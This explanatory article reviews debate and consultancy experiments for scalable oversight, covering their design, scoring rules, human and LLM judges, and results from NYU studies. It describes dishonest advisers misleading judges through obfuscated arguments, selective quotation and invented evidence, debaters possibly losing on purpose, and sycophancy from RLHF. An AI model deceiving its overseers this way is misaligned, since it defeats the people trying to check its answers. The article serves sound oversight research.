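# Human judges in AI debate and consultancy experiments, and how they compare with LLM judges

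## What debate and consultancy experiments ask of a judge

Debate and consultancy experiments test whether a person, called the judge, can find the right answer with help from advisers who know more than the judge and may be arguing for something false. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, reads the advisers' arguments or asks them questions, and then picks an answer. In most recent studies, the advisers are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, while in consultancy a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it.

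These studies address a problem with how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the predicted scores become the reward in further training. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters can't tell true from false, training will favour whatever sounds true. A rater can check a summary of a news article by reading the article, but may have little to go on except the model's own explanation when rating a long proof in unfamiliar mathematics. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do, and debate is one of the main candidates.

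### The 2018 proposal and its premise

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which sorts tasks by how hard they are for a person to demonstrate or judge. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can't demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still recognise a good performance. For harder tasks, the person can't judge the result either, because it may contain a flaw too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the alleged flaw may not be real, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until the two systems reach a point that the person can check.

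In a debate, two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. Developers would train the agents by having them play against each other, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. Go also illustrates how a judge could evaluate agents more capable than themselves. A novice can't assess a single move by a top Go program, but can let two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score at the end.

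Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a conversation about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at each step, and nobody ever lists all the considerations. The hope is that a full list is unnecessary because, if both agents are strong and each picks its best line of argument, one path through the tree of possible arguments is evidence about the whole tree.

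In a mathematical version of this, an algorithm with a modest computing budget (polynomial time) replaces the human judge. Working alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If it checks an answer from one adviser, it can solve those in NP, and if it judges an optimally played debate, it can solve those in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, in which the judge never makes a mistake and the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later removed one unrealistic assumption, that the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. Its protocols let the honest side win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. These results don't address whether a person can follow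 the argument.

Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. If not, the same training teaches it to lie well. Irving and colleagues say that whether the premise holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and they list reasons to doubt it with human judges. People have belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. They may also lose track of a long exchange even when they could check each step.

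The 2018 evidence could not settle this. In the one formal experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the six. People took part only in informal games on a prototype website, where they argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Lying was very hard in these games, but the subject was an easy one.

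In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue for experiments with people. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust may reach better answers than they could alone, while a judge who enjoys having their bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. Their intuition is that there could be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. Research on the debaters alone would not show which side of that threshold ordinary people are on.

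Early trials with human debaters and human judges contradicted an important part of the premise. The project's first progress report, *Writeup*, describes dishonest debaters who dodged direct questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Structured rules helped with that, but in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a harder problem they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long chain of plausible steps, a few of which are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find a false step, and can only say that there must be one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge has no good way to tell the two apart. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they had no fix. Obfuscation is probably harder with questions about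 a short story, which many later experiments use, since either debater can search the text for the line that settles the question.

### How to mark a judge's answers

Oversight is hard to test on the systems that worry people most, because they are more capable than any human and nobody could say whether the judge had got the answer right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way round this called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. The non-experts are therefore in roughly the position that everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that someone can catch their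 mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, which removes the need for experts. Debate and consultancy experiments generally do the same. In Bowman's trial, participants chatted with an error-prone assistant about exam questions, or about a story of some 5,000 words with a five-minute limit. There was no debate, and nobody told the model to lie. With the assistant, people beat the model's own score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided score by up to 36. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person did too well alone (84% and 89%, where the other four averaged 57% and 49%). Dropping them is defensible, since a person who already knows the answer has no oversight problem to solve, but it shows how much these designs depend on the judge being less capable than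 the adviser.

Experiments can keep the judge at a disadvantage to the advisers in two ways. One is information asymmetry, where the advisers can read a source text and the judge can't. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 as a stand-in for superior intelligence. It lets researchers be fairly sure that the judge doesn't already know the answer. When Michael and colleagues hid science-fiction stories from their judges and asked for an opinion before the debate began, the judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

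The other is a capability gap, a difference in knowledge or skill that exists even when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that tests should include such gaps because future systems will presumably differ from people in reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge, as well as in what they have read. They had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics and logic questions that both could see in full. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a similar gap with human judges. Members of the public judged claims about obscure scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser and no secret text.

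A capability gap is closer to the situation that researchers care about, but it is harder to establish because some judges will already know the answer and nobody has a good way to measure the gap. For their LLM judges, Carro and colleagues use the models' benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge are a limited measure.

### One question under each condition

Here is an invented example with information asymmetry. At the end of a short story, a lighthouse keeper puts out his lamp during a storm, and the question is why. Answer A, which is correct, is that he wanted to hide the harbour from a raiding ship. Answer B is that he had run out of oil.

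In the **unaided baseline**, which some papers call the naive judge, the judge gets only the question and the two answers. Many judges would pick B because running out of oil is the more ordinary explanation. Over a large set of questions about stories the judges haven't read, the accuracy of such hunches should be near chance.

In **consultancy**, the judge talks to one adviser who has read the story. Suppose the researchers have assigned it answer B. The consultant quotes a genuine line about the oil drum being almost empty. When the judge asks whether any more oil arrived, the consultant truthfully replies that no boat could land during the storm, but leaves out the supply boat that came two days earlier. The judge picks B and is wrong. In a different session, the consultant has answer A, quotes a passage in which the keeper watches strange sails on the horizon, and answers follow-up questions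 without needing to hide anything. The two sessions may look much the same to the judge.

**Debate** puts both advisers in front of the judge. The one defending B again quotes the empty drum. Its opponent quotes the delivery of oil two days before the storm. The defender of B can suggest that the new barrels leaked, but when the opponent asks for a line that says so, there isn't one. The judge picks A. This depends on the opponent noticing the passage about the supply boat. If it doesn't, the judge is hardly better off than in consultancy and may be more confident in the wrong answer.

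In the final condition, the **topline**, the judge reads the whole story and answers. The topline shows how much of the remaining error comes from the question itself, through ambiguity or carelessness, and roughly the best accuracy a judge could reach with any form of advice. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran this condition with LLM judges. For people, they used the 89% accuracy that the question set's creators reported for annotators who answered the hard questions with the text in front of them.

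To study a capability gap, researchers would need a question on a different subject from the lighthouse. They might ask which of two chemical reactions releases more heat and give the judge and advisers exactly the same facts. The advisers' advantage would then be that they understand those facts better.

In debate experiments, researchers usually assign the sides, so one debater must defend a falsehood. In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may both choose the same one. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides for tests, especially with human debaters, who might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit.

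### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a comparison for debate, and they assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend with 50% probability, partly to make the comparison fair. The judge of a two-sided debate starts with no reason to favour either answer, and the even split puts the judge of a consultant in the same position. If the consultant were right nine times in ten, a judge who always agreed would score 90% without evaluating anything.

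Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, in which a person approves or disapproves of one model's output with no opponent to criticise it. A model trained on human approval may drift into telling raters what they want to hear (sycophancy), whereas the consultant is instructed to mislead in half its sessions. Michael and colleagues therefore call consultancy a worst-case variant of RLHF. They also note that a real model may well be right more than half the time, which is one reason some researchers consider consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

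### Scoring

Judge accuracy is the share of sessions in which the judge picks the right answer. With two answers, guessing gives 50%. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues run every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, and average the two results. Let $a$ be the share of sessions in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and $b$ the share in which the judge accepts it when it is wrong. Then

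$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}$$

A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones scores (0.9 + 0.6) / 2, or 75%. If the consultant always persuades the judge, $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 and accuracy is (1 + 0) / 2, or 50%, because the consultant is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. A judge who never believes the consultant also scores 50%. Accuracy rises with the difference between $a$ and $b$, which is how much more often the judge believes the consultant when it is right than when it is wrong.

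The consultant's overall win rate is the average of $a$ and $b$, and once that rate passes 50%, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 150% minus the win rate. If a consultant wins 80% of its sessions, the judge's accuracy can be at most 70%. So when researchers make consultants more persuasive and judges do worse, some of the decline may follow from the scoring. Khan and colleagues add the end point, 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate, to their data when they fit a line.

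Debate has no such ceiling, because two copies of the same model can't both win. Accuracy is the share of debates won by the copy with the right answer. If both copies become more persuasive, accuracy rises or falls depending on which one benefits more, so an experiment can test the 2018 premise by measuring that change.

### Why use language models as judges

Human judging is slow and expensive. Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of annotators' time for their human study. Kenton and colleagues used LLMs in place of human judges to cut costs and try variations faster, which let them run nine sets of questions with roughly 5 million model calls. Carro and colleagues used both kinds of judge, and analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by LLMs.

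The original plan for debate also included machine judges. Irving and colleagues expected that people would never have time to judge every debate in training, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts. They reasoned that this model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging should be easier than debating. An LLM judge in an experiment may therefore be a cheap substitute for a human participant, or a prototype of the judge that developers would use in training.

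Either use raises the question of whether LLM judges make the same mistakes as people. Equal accuracy wouldn't show that they do, because two judges who each score 75% on the same hundred questions might miss the same 25 or have no mistakes in common. A debater trained to please one of them could then learn tricks that don't work on the other. There is reason to suspect that LLM and human judges err differently. Khan and colleagues found strong biases in their LLM judges, including one towards an answer's position in the transcript, and ran each debate in both orders to compensate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to current models, whose training leans towards answering questions directly, and they call for studies with human judges as a comparison. Irving and colleagues proposed the basic check in 2018, which is to see whether a person and the model reach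 the same verdict when shown the same debate.

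## The web interface and the path of one session

In the study by Khan and colleagues, the judges worked entirely on a web page the researchers had built for it. Most of the page's features are meant to rule out other explanations for why a judge was right or wrong, such as one adviser having more room to write or a debater inventing a line of the story.

### Recruitment, training and filtering

Khan and colleagues hired 30 judges through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators through referrals. They asked for fluent English speakers with strong general reasoning skills and paid $35 an hour, including during training.

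Training lasted a week. Each recruit answered 24 questions, six in each of four formats: static debate, interactive debate, static consultancy and interactive consultancy. In the static formats the judge reads a finished transcript, and in the interactive ones the judge can write to the advisers between rounds. After each answer, the page showed the recruit which answer was correct. The training questions were easy ones about articles from the magazine *Slate*, whereas the experiment used hard questions about science-fiction stories. The researchers wanted this mismatch because, if debate is ever used on questions whose answers nobody can check, its judges will have to train on easier questions with known answers.

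Khan and colleagues used the next week to choose which recruits to keep. The recruits judged 24 more sessions, this time on the hard questions and without seeing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues measured how closely each recruit's answers matched the group's consensus, because selecting on accuracy would have required an answer key that a real overseer wouldn't have. They also graded the recruits' written explanations high, medium or low. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone with a low grade, which left 21. When they later ranked the recruits by accuracy, the order was much the same as for agreement, so the filter probably did select better judges, though from a pool that Pareto had already vetted.

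After five weeks of trial runs, the 21 judges had four weeks to answer the 47 questions of the main test. From the filtering week onwards, they got no feedback on whether their answers were right. Feedback could have taught them the habits of these particular models, such as how a debater tends to write when it has a weak case, and made later sessions easier than earlier ones.

### Which sessions a judge gets

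The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator got right with unlimited reading time and that fewer than half got right with 45 seconds. Each question has four possible answers, but the page showed only the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had named the best distractor.

The researchers used each story only once with their human judges, because a person who had judged one question about a story would already know some of the plot when judging another. This left 200 usable questions for all the human experiments together. An LLM judge can be given the same question many times, because it remembers nothing from one run to the next.

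The same problem arises when comparing formats, since a judge can't take the same question first as a debate and then as a consultancy. The researchers used a Latin square, a rotation that spreads the formats evenly over questions and judges. For example, one judge gets question 1 as a static debate while another gets it as an interactive consultancy. Each judge took the questions in a random order. The models wrote a new transcript for every session, so two judges with the same question and format read different arguments. This kept the result for a question from depending on one unusually good or bad transcript.

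The software also randomised which answer appeared as A and which as B, in case judges tended to favour one position. In consultancy, it chose at random for each session whether the consultant defended the right answer. An exact half-and-half split for each judge could have leaked information, because a judge who had agreed with several consultants in a row might have expected some of the next ones to be wrong.

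### The transcript and the quotation check

For a static debate, the page shows the question, the two answers and the full transcript of three rounds. It highlights quotations in green if they occur in the story and in yellow if they don't.

The researchers instructed the debaters to put a tag around anything they quoted. To choose the colour, the software strips the punctuation from the quotation and the story, puts both into lower case, and looks for an exact match. If a debater in the lighthouse example quoted "the oil drum was almost empty" and the story contained those words, the line would turn green. If the debater changed "almost" to "completely", it would turn yellow. The software doesn't check untagged quotations, and the researchers instruct LLM judges to treat them as unverified. The debaters also see the result of the check, so either can point out in the next round that the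 other's evidence is made up.

Khan and colleagues say that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who can't see the text would have no way to find out. The judges seem to have depended on it heavily. Of the 16 who filled in a questionnaire during the trial runs, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

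The check stops invented evidence but not genuine evidence that misleads. The consultant who quoted the passage about the nearly empty oil drum and left out the supply boat would have passed the check, and the quote would have had a green line on the screen.

### Rounds, length and who speaks last

Each of the two debaters could write at most 150 words per turn, and a consultant could write at most 300, so three rounds of either format contained at most 900 words of argument. The first trial runs had no limits, which left open the possibility that debate did better only because two advisers wrote more than one did. The researchers gave consultants twice the debaters' limit to rule this out.

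Length limits also mattered for the LLM judges, because these judges favoured longer arguments even when the arguments were worse. Human judges may share some of this preference, since 9 of the 16 who answered the questionnaire found longer debate arguments easier to judge, and 6 saw no difference. The researchers asked debaters for about 100 words. Language models don't reliably keep to a word count, so the researchers also rejected drafts below 70 words or above 150, and cut an argument short when too few drafts complied.

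Equal length doesn't quite mean equal information, though, because a consultant can spend all 900 words on one answer, while a debater has 450 and has to use some of them to respond to the opponent.

In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time and could see only the earlier rounds. If one debater always wrote second, it could attack the other's points just before the judge decided, and the other couldn't reply. Carro and colleagues also had debaters write simultaneously, because earlier experiments suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. Neither debater can answer claims made in the final round, but simultaneous writing gives both the same opportunity to make such claims.

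Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because that was the fewest that allowed a real exchange. Debaters had instructions to set out their case in the first round for someone who hadn't read the story, attack the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's attack in the third. Three rounds also gave an interactive judge two chances to ask questions. Fixing the number prevented judges from stopping too early, a common mistake in the earlier study by Michael and colleagues. Of the 16 people who answered the questionnaire, none reported usually deciding after the first round, and 7 thought more than three rounds would be useful.

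### Questions and the final answer

At the start of an interactive session, the judge sees only the first round. The judge can use a text box below it to ask either debater to clarify something, or to point them towards whatever seems most important. Both debaters see what the judge writes. The models take about 30 to 60 seconds to produce the next round.

For static consultancy, Khan and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, question the consultant, and the human judge read the finished conversation. Without questions, the consultant would just have given a speech. This setup keeps the amount of human effort the same in static debate and static consultancy, but it also means that the judge is assessing answers to the model's questions.

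To finish, the judge divides 100% between the two answers in steps of five percentage points, with at most 95% on either. The page doesn't accept an even split, and the answer with the higher percentage counts as the judge's choice. The judge must also write an explanation before submitting. The researchers had used such explanations to help select the judges, and later used them to help work out why judges had gone wrong. After submitting, the judge moves to the next question without being told whether the last answer was right.

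### Why honest probabilities pay

Judge accuracy treats a correct answer given with 55% confidence and one given with 95% as equal. To tell them apart, researchers use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the judge's stated probability and the true answer into a number. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. These studies use two rules:

$$\text{Brier score} = (1-p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log score} = \log_2 p$$

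Brier scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The best possible log score is also 0. A judge who says 50% scores −1, and the score falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a judge who is certain of the wrong answer scores $-\infty$.

Suppose a judge has read a debate and is 70% sure that answer A is correct. The judge could report 70%, or a higher or lower figure. The table gives the expected score for each report, calculated from the judge's actual belief of 70%.

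| Reported probability of A | Brier score if A is correct | Brier score if B is correct | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.88 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 | −1.35 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.29 | −2.00 |

The honest report scores best on average under both rules. Claiming 95% instead improves the score a little when A is correct but worsens it a lot when A is wrong. The log rule penalizes overconfidence more heavily, so under it a judge who claims 95% here would do worse on average than one who says 50%.

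This holds for any belief. If the judge's true belief in A is $q$ and the judge reports $r$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and $(r-q)^2$ is smallest when $r = q$. For the log score, Michael and colleagues prove that the expected loss from misreporting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. For the judge who believes 70% and reports 95%, the divergence is about 0.47.

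A rule that paid out $p$ would not have this property. A judge who was 70% confident in A would expect a payment of $0.7r + 0.3(1-r)$, which rises with $r$, so the judge would do best to claim 100% every time.

During training, the page showed Khan's recruits a running score based on a quadratic rule. The rule gives judges the best expected score when they report their true confidence, but many recruits concluded that they could maximise their score by answering every question as confidently as possible. The researchers removed the score after the filtering week and told the judges to aim for confidence that matched how often they were right. They also had every judge complete a calibration game on the forecasting site Metaculus, which took one to two hours and was paid at the usual rate.

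### Live sessions between people

Michael and colleagues kept the score visible on the screen and made it part of the judge's decision. Their sessions were written exchanges between people, run from February to August 2023. The 19 participants all worked for New York University and took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Participants could log in and take a turn at any time, but the researchers also set aside hours each week so that exchanges could run in close to real time.

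A screenshot of the judge's page shows the transcript in a panel on the right. A panel on the left collects every passage that the debaters have quoted, arranged in the order in which the passages occur in the story, so the judge can slowly piece together the plot. Verified quotations are yellow here, the colour that Khan and colleagues later used for unverified ones. The judge types a comment and sets a probability for each answer. A small bar chart shows the score that the judge would get by stopping now, with one bar for each answer in case that answer is correct. The judge then either ends the session or pays a small penalty for another round. The full score is

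$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue.

The penalty is meant to preserve the judge's disadvantage. With unlimited rounds, a judge could keep asking until the debaters had quoted the whole story. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation, and a consultant got double both limits. One round could therefore reveal at most 500 characters of the story, or 1.8% of the average length of 27,700. The penalty of 0.05 is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure makes up for it by becoming 92% sure. It doesn't depend on the probabilities the judge reports, so the judge still has the same incentive to report them honestly.

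Each debater's score was the log of the judge's final probability for their answer, with no penalty for length. If the penalty for extra rounds had applied to debaters too, a debater who expected to lose could have scored better by losing quickly, perhaps by arguing badly on purpose. Participants earned an hourly wage that did not depend on their scores. The researchers ranked them on leaderboards by average score and asked them to do as well as they could.

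Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so that neither could frame the story first and a dishonest debater had to come up with a convincing account without seeing the honest one. After that they took turns, the judge first, then debater A, then debater B, because this made the thread easier to follow. Debater B therefore always spoke last before the judge, but since sides were random, this shouldn't have favoured the honest or the dishonest debater overall. The judge saw neither speech in a round until both were in, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and an attentive judge might otherwise have noticed.

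Judges were given a part in the conversation because of problems in pilot sessions where they had none. In those sessions, the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. They were often unsure whether they had dealt with a point, so they argued it again, while judges' basic confusions went unaddressed. The sessions also tended to end too soon, because honest debaters, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing they had been.

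One of the published transcripts shows a judge using the controls. The researchers picked it because debate succeeded on a question where consultancy had failed. The question is why a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. Debater A, who has the correct answer, says that Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats, and debater B says that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge starts at 50% for each. A quotes a report in which the arrested Cubans complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. B quotes Pashkov saying that he favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moves to 70% for B, complains that A's evidence didn't mention arms, and asks whether the fat little Russian is Pashkov. A points out that the evidence did mention arms, and quotes Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. The judge moves to 60% for A and asks how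 exactly the Cubans were framed. A then quotes a passage about Pashkov planting their invoice in a stolen car, and the judge gives A 99% and ends the session. The log of 0.99 is about −0.01, so nearly all of this judge's loss came from the penalty for continuing. The judge had misread the first round, and someone reading a finished transcript could not have raised the point and been corrected.

After each session, everyone saw the right answer and filled in a form. Judges explained why they had been right or wrong and reported how compelling each side's evidence was, how clearly each had argued and how well the debaters had answered each other. Participants also guessed who the others were, since the site hid names until the form was complete. The group met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback because they wanted to know how well debate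 works once everyone is good at it, and they had a limited number of sessions for participants to reach that level. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback so that their judging would stay the same throughout.

### A questionnaire with one debate per person

Carro and colleagues recruited members of the public rather than using a trained panel. They used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted anyone whose first language was English and who had a 95% approval rate on the site. The study ran on LimeSurvey, software for online questionnaires. Each participant judged only one debate, so nothing learned in one session could affect the next. This design requires far more people. The study had 507 participants, whereas Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements from 21.

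A participant in the basic debate condition sees two statements about a scientific or technological development, only one of which is true. One of the ten topics is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. The participant picks the statement that seems true and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate in which each side gets three turns of at most 100 words, a limit meant to hold their attention. After the debate, they pick a statement and rate their confidence again.

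Asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate provides an individual baseline. Khan and colleagues measured unaided accuracy in a separate experiment, which gives a group average but can't show whether a particular judge changed their mind. With two answers from each judge, researchers can count how many the debate moved to the right answer and how many it moved to the wrong one. This matters more for real-world subjects, because judges may already have a view, which is very unlikely with an obscure science-fiction story.

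The confidence scale runs from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so its ratings aren't probabilities. A judge who picks a statement with a confidence of 0 is presumably guessing, which as a probability would be 50%. The ratings can show whether more confident judges are right more often, but computing a Brier or log score would require converting them to probabilities first.

This study has no hidden text to check quotations against. Instead, each debater must argue in line with a general position on the topic, for example that supersonic airliners once flew commercially or that they never existed. Carro and colleagues added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise argue for the same position in different words, leaving the judge with nothing to decide. They also prepared two versions of each debate, with the order of the arguments swapped, to balance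 any effect of order.

Some participants then discussed the debate and answered a third time. In one condition, they joined a group of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, who opened the discussion, encouraged people to speak and closed it after 3 to 10 minutes. In another, one person discussed the debate with two language models, each assigned one of the statements. The person and each model had three turns of up to 50 words.

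### Code, two outputs and a search box

Two small pilots at New York University tried to create a skill gap between judges and models while letting the judges see the whole question. The five judges had no programming experience, and all had previously judged for Khan and colleagues. The page showed them a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and they had to choose the output the code would produce. They questioned either two debating models or a single consultant. Each judge had two debates and two consultancies per pilot.

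In one question, the code appears to convert a number into another base, and it is given the number 8 and base 3. The correct conversion is 22, which is one of the two answer choices, but the code returns 222 because it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. A programmer can work this out in a minute by following the code line by line, while a non-programmer has to decide whose account of the code to believe.

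Since no text was hidden, the software had no quotations to verify. Instead, the page had a search box connected to Bing, so that judges could look up what a command does without relying on either model. A search can help a judge find out whether an explanation is true, if the judge knows what to look for, whereas a quotation tool only confirms that certain words exist in a source. In the second pilot, which used harder problems, the researchers also gave the models a step-by-step record of the code running, to make their arguments more concrete. The model with the wrong answer got a record that another model had altered to support that answer. Judges rarely used the search box, and in both pilots they visited fewer than one website per session on average.

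## Experiments in which people argued and people judged

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University ran three experiments in which people wrote the arguments and other people judged them. In the first two, reading the arguments made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. In the third, judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant.

### The reading test

All three experiments used the same question set, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). To build it, 22 hired writers read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each. Three quarters of the texts come from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain books, and most of those are science-fiction stories.

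The writers earned bonuses for questions that people could answer after careful reading but not in a hurry. Five people tried each question with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to pick an answer. Three to five others read the whole text and took as long as they liked. About half of the 6,737 questions count as hard, meaning that most of the hurried group got them wrong. To estimate the best possible score, Pang and colleagues took a sample of questions, had three new readers answer each one without a time limit, and scored the majority answer, which was right on 97.0% of easy questions and 89.1% of hard ones. A single careful reader would probably score a little lower.

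The question set may be rather favourable to debate, because an honest debater can often win by finding the right passage. Readers thought that only 26% of the hard questions required a third or more of the text. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused some of the questions, reports that a few extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most of them (and that some had annotation errors).

### Two studies in which arguments didn't help

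For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 freelance writers to argue for answers to these questions. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each, copied from the story. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The writers produced 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, and half of the arguments were for wrong answers.

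The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. They had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets from both sides, and some saw the arguments as well. Three workers judged each question in each condition.

Showing judges snippets improved their accuracy, but adding arguments to the snippets didn't improve it further. Parrish and colleagues break accuracy down by how they had selected the wrong answer. In the largest group, about half the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the snippets and 71.7% with the snippets and arguments. Writers on opposite sides had picked the snippets, so even judges who saw them without the arguments had evidence chosen by both sides.

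The arguments influenced people, but not in a useful way. Workers were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, even though arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled. Those 21 were about as accurate as the workers who kept reading the arguments.

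Lack of time was probably not the main problem. Accuracy hardly changed between trials with time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the median worker with arguments to read submitted an answer after 57 seconds. Parrish and colleagues thought a likelier explanation was that neither writer had to answer the other, so judges couldn't see which case held up under criticism.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by having new writers rebut each of the existing arguments. They also chose judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and allowed them five minutes per judgement. Judges always had the story and the snippets. They gave one answer after the first round and another after the rebuttals, using a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant "abstain".

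At first, the payments made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure. Judges turned out to be more confident than the researchers had expected, and several said that they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to appear indecisive. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75%. These are the results after the rebuttals:

| Payment rule | Arguments shown | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
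|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain below 60% | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstain below 75% | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain below 75% | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the first rule, judges who saw arguments were slightly less accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rebuttals made very little difference. Under the same rule, judges who saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% after.

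Bad writing doesn't seem to explain this. When members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals out of ten, every category averaged above 7, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they attacked. But Parrish and colleagues noticed that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers to these questions were defensible, though one was better. They suspect this makes reading comprehension an especially difficult subject for debate.

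I think a more basic problem is that these judges didn't need the debaters much.

Judges who had the story but no arguments were right on about 81% of the questions they chose to answer, which left little room for arguments to improve their accuracy.

### The 2023 study with hidden stories

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges could not read the story and saw only what the debaters quoted, but they could ask questions and request extra rounds for a small penalty. The debated questions were hard, but every annotator who had no time limit had answered them correctly. The researchers excluded questions that annotators thought needed only a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to establish the answer.

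People judged all 413 sessions that Michael and colleagues collected, but in some the adviser was GPT-4, then a leading language model.

| Advisers and format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
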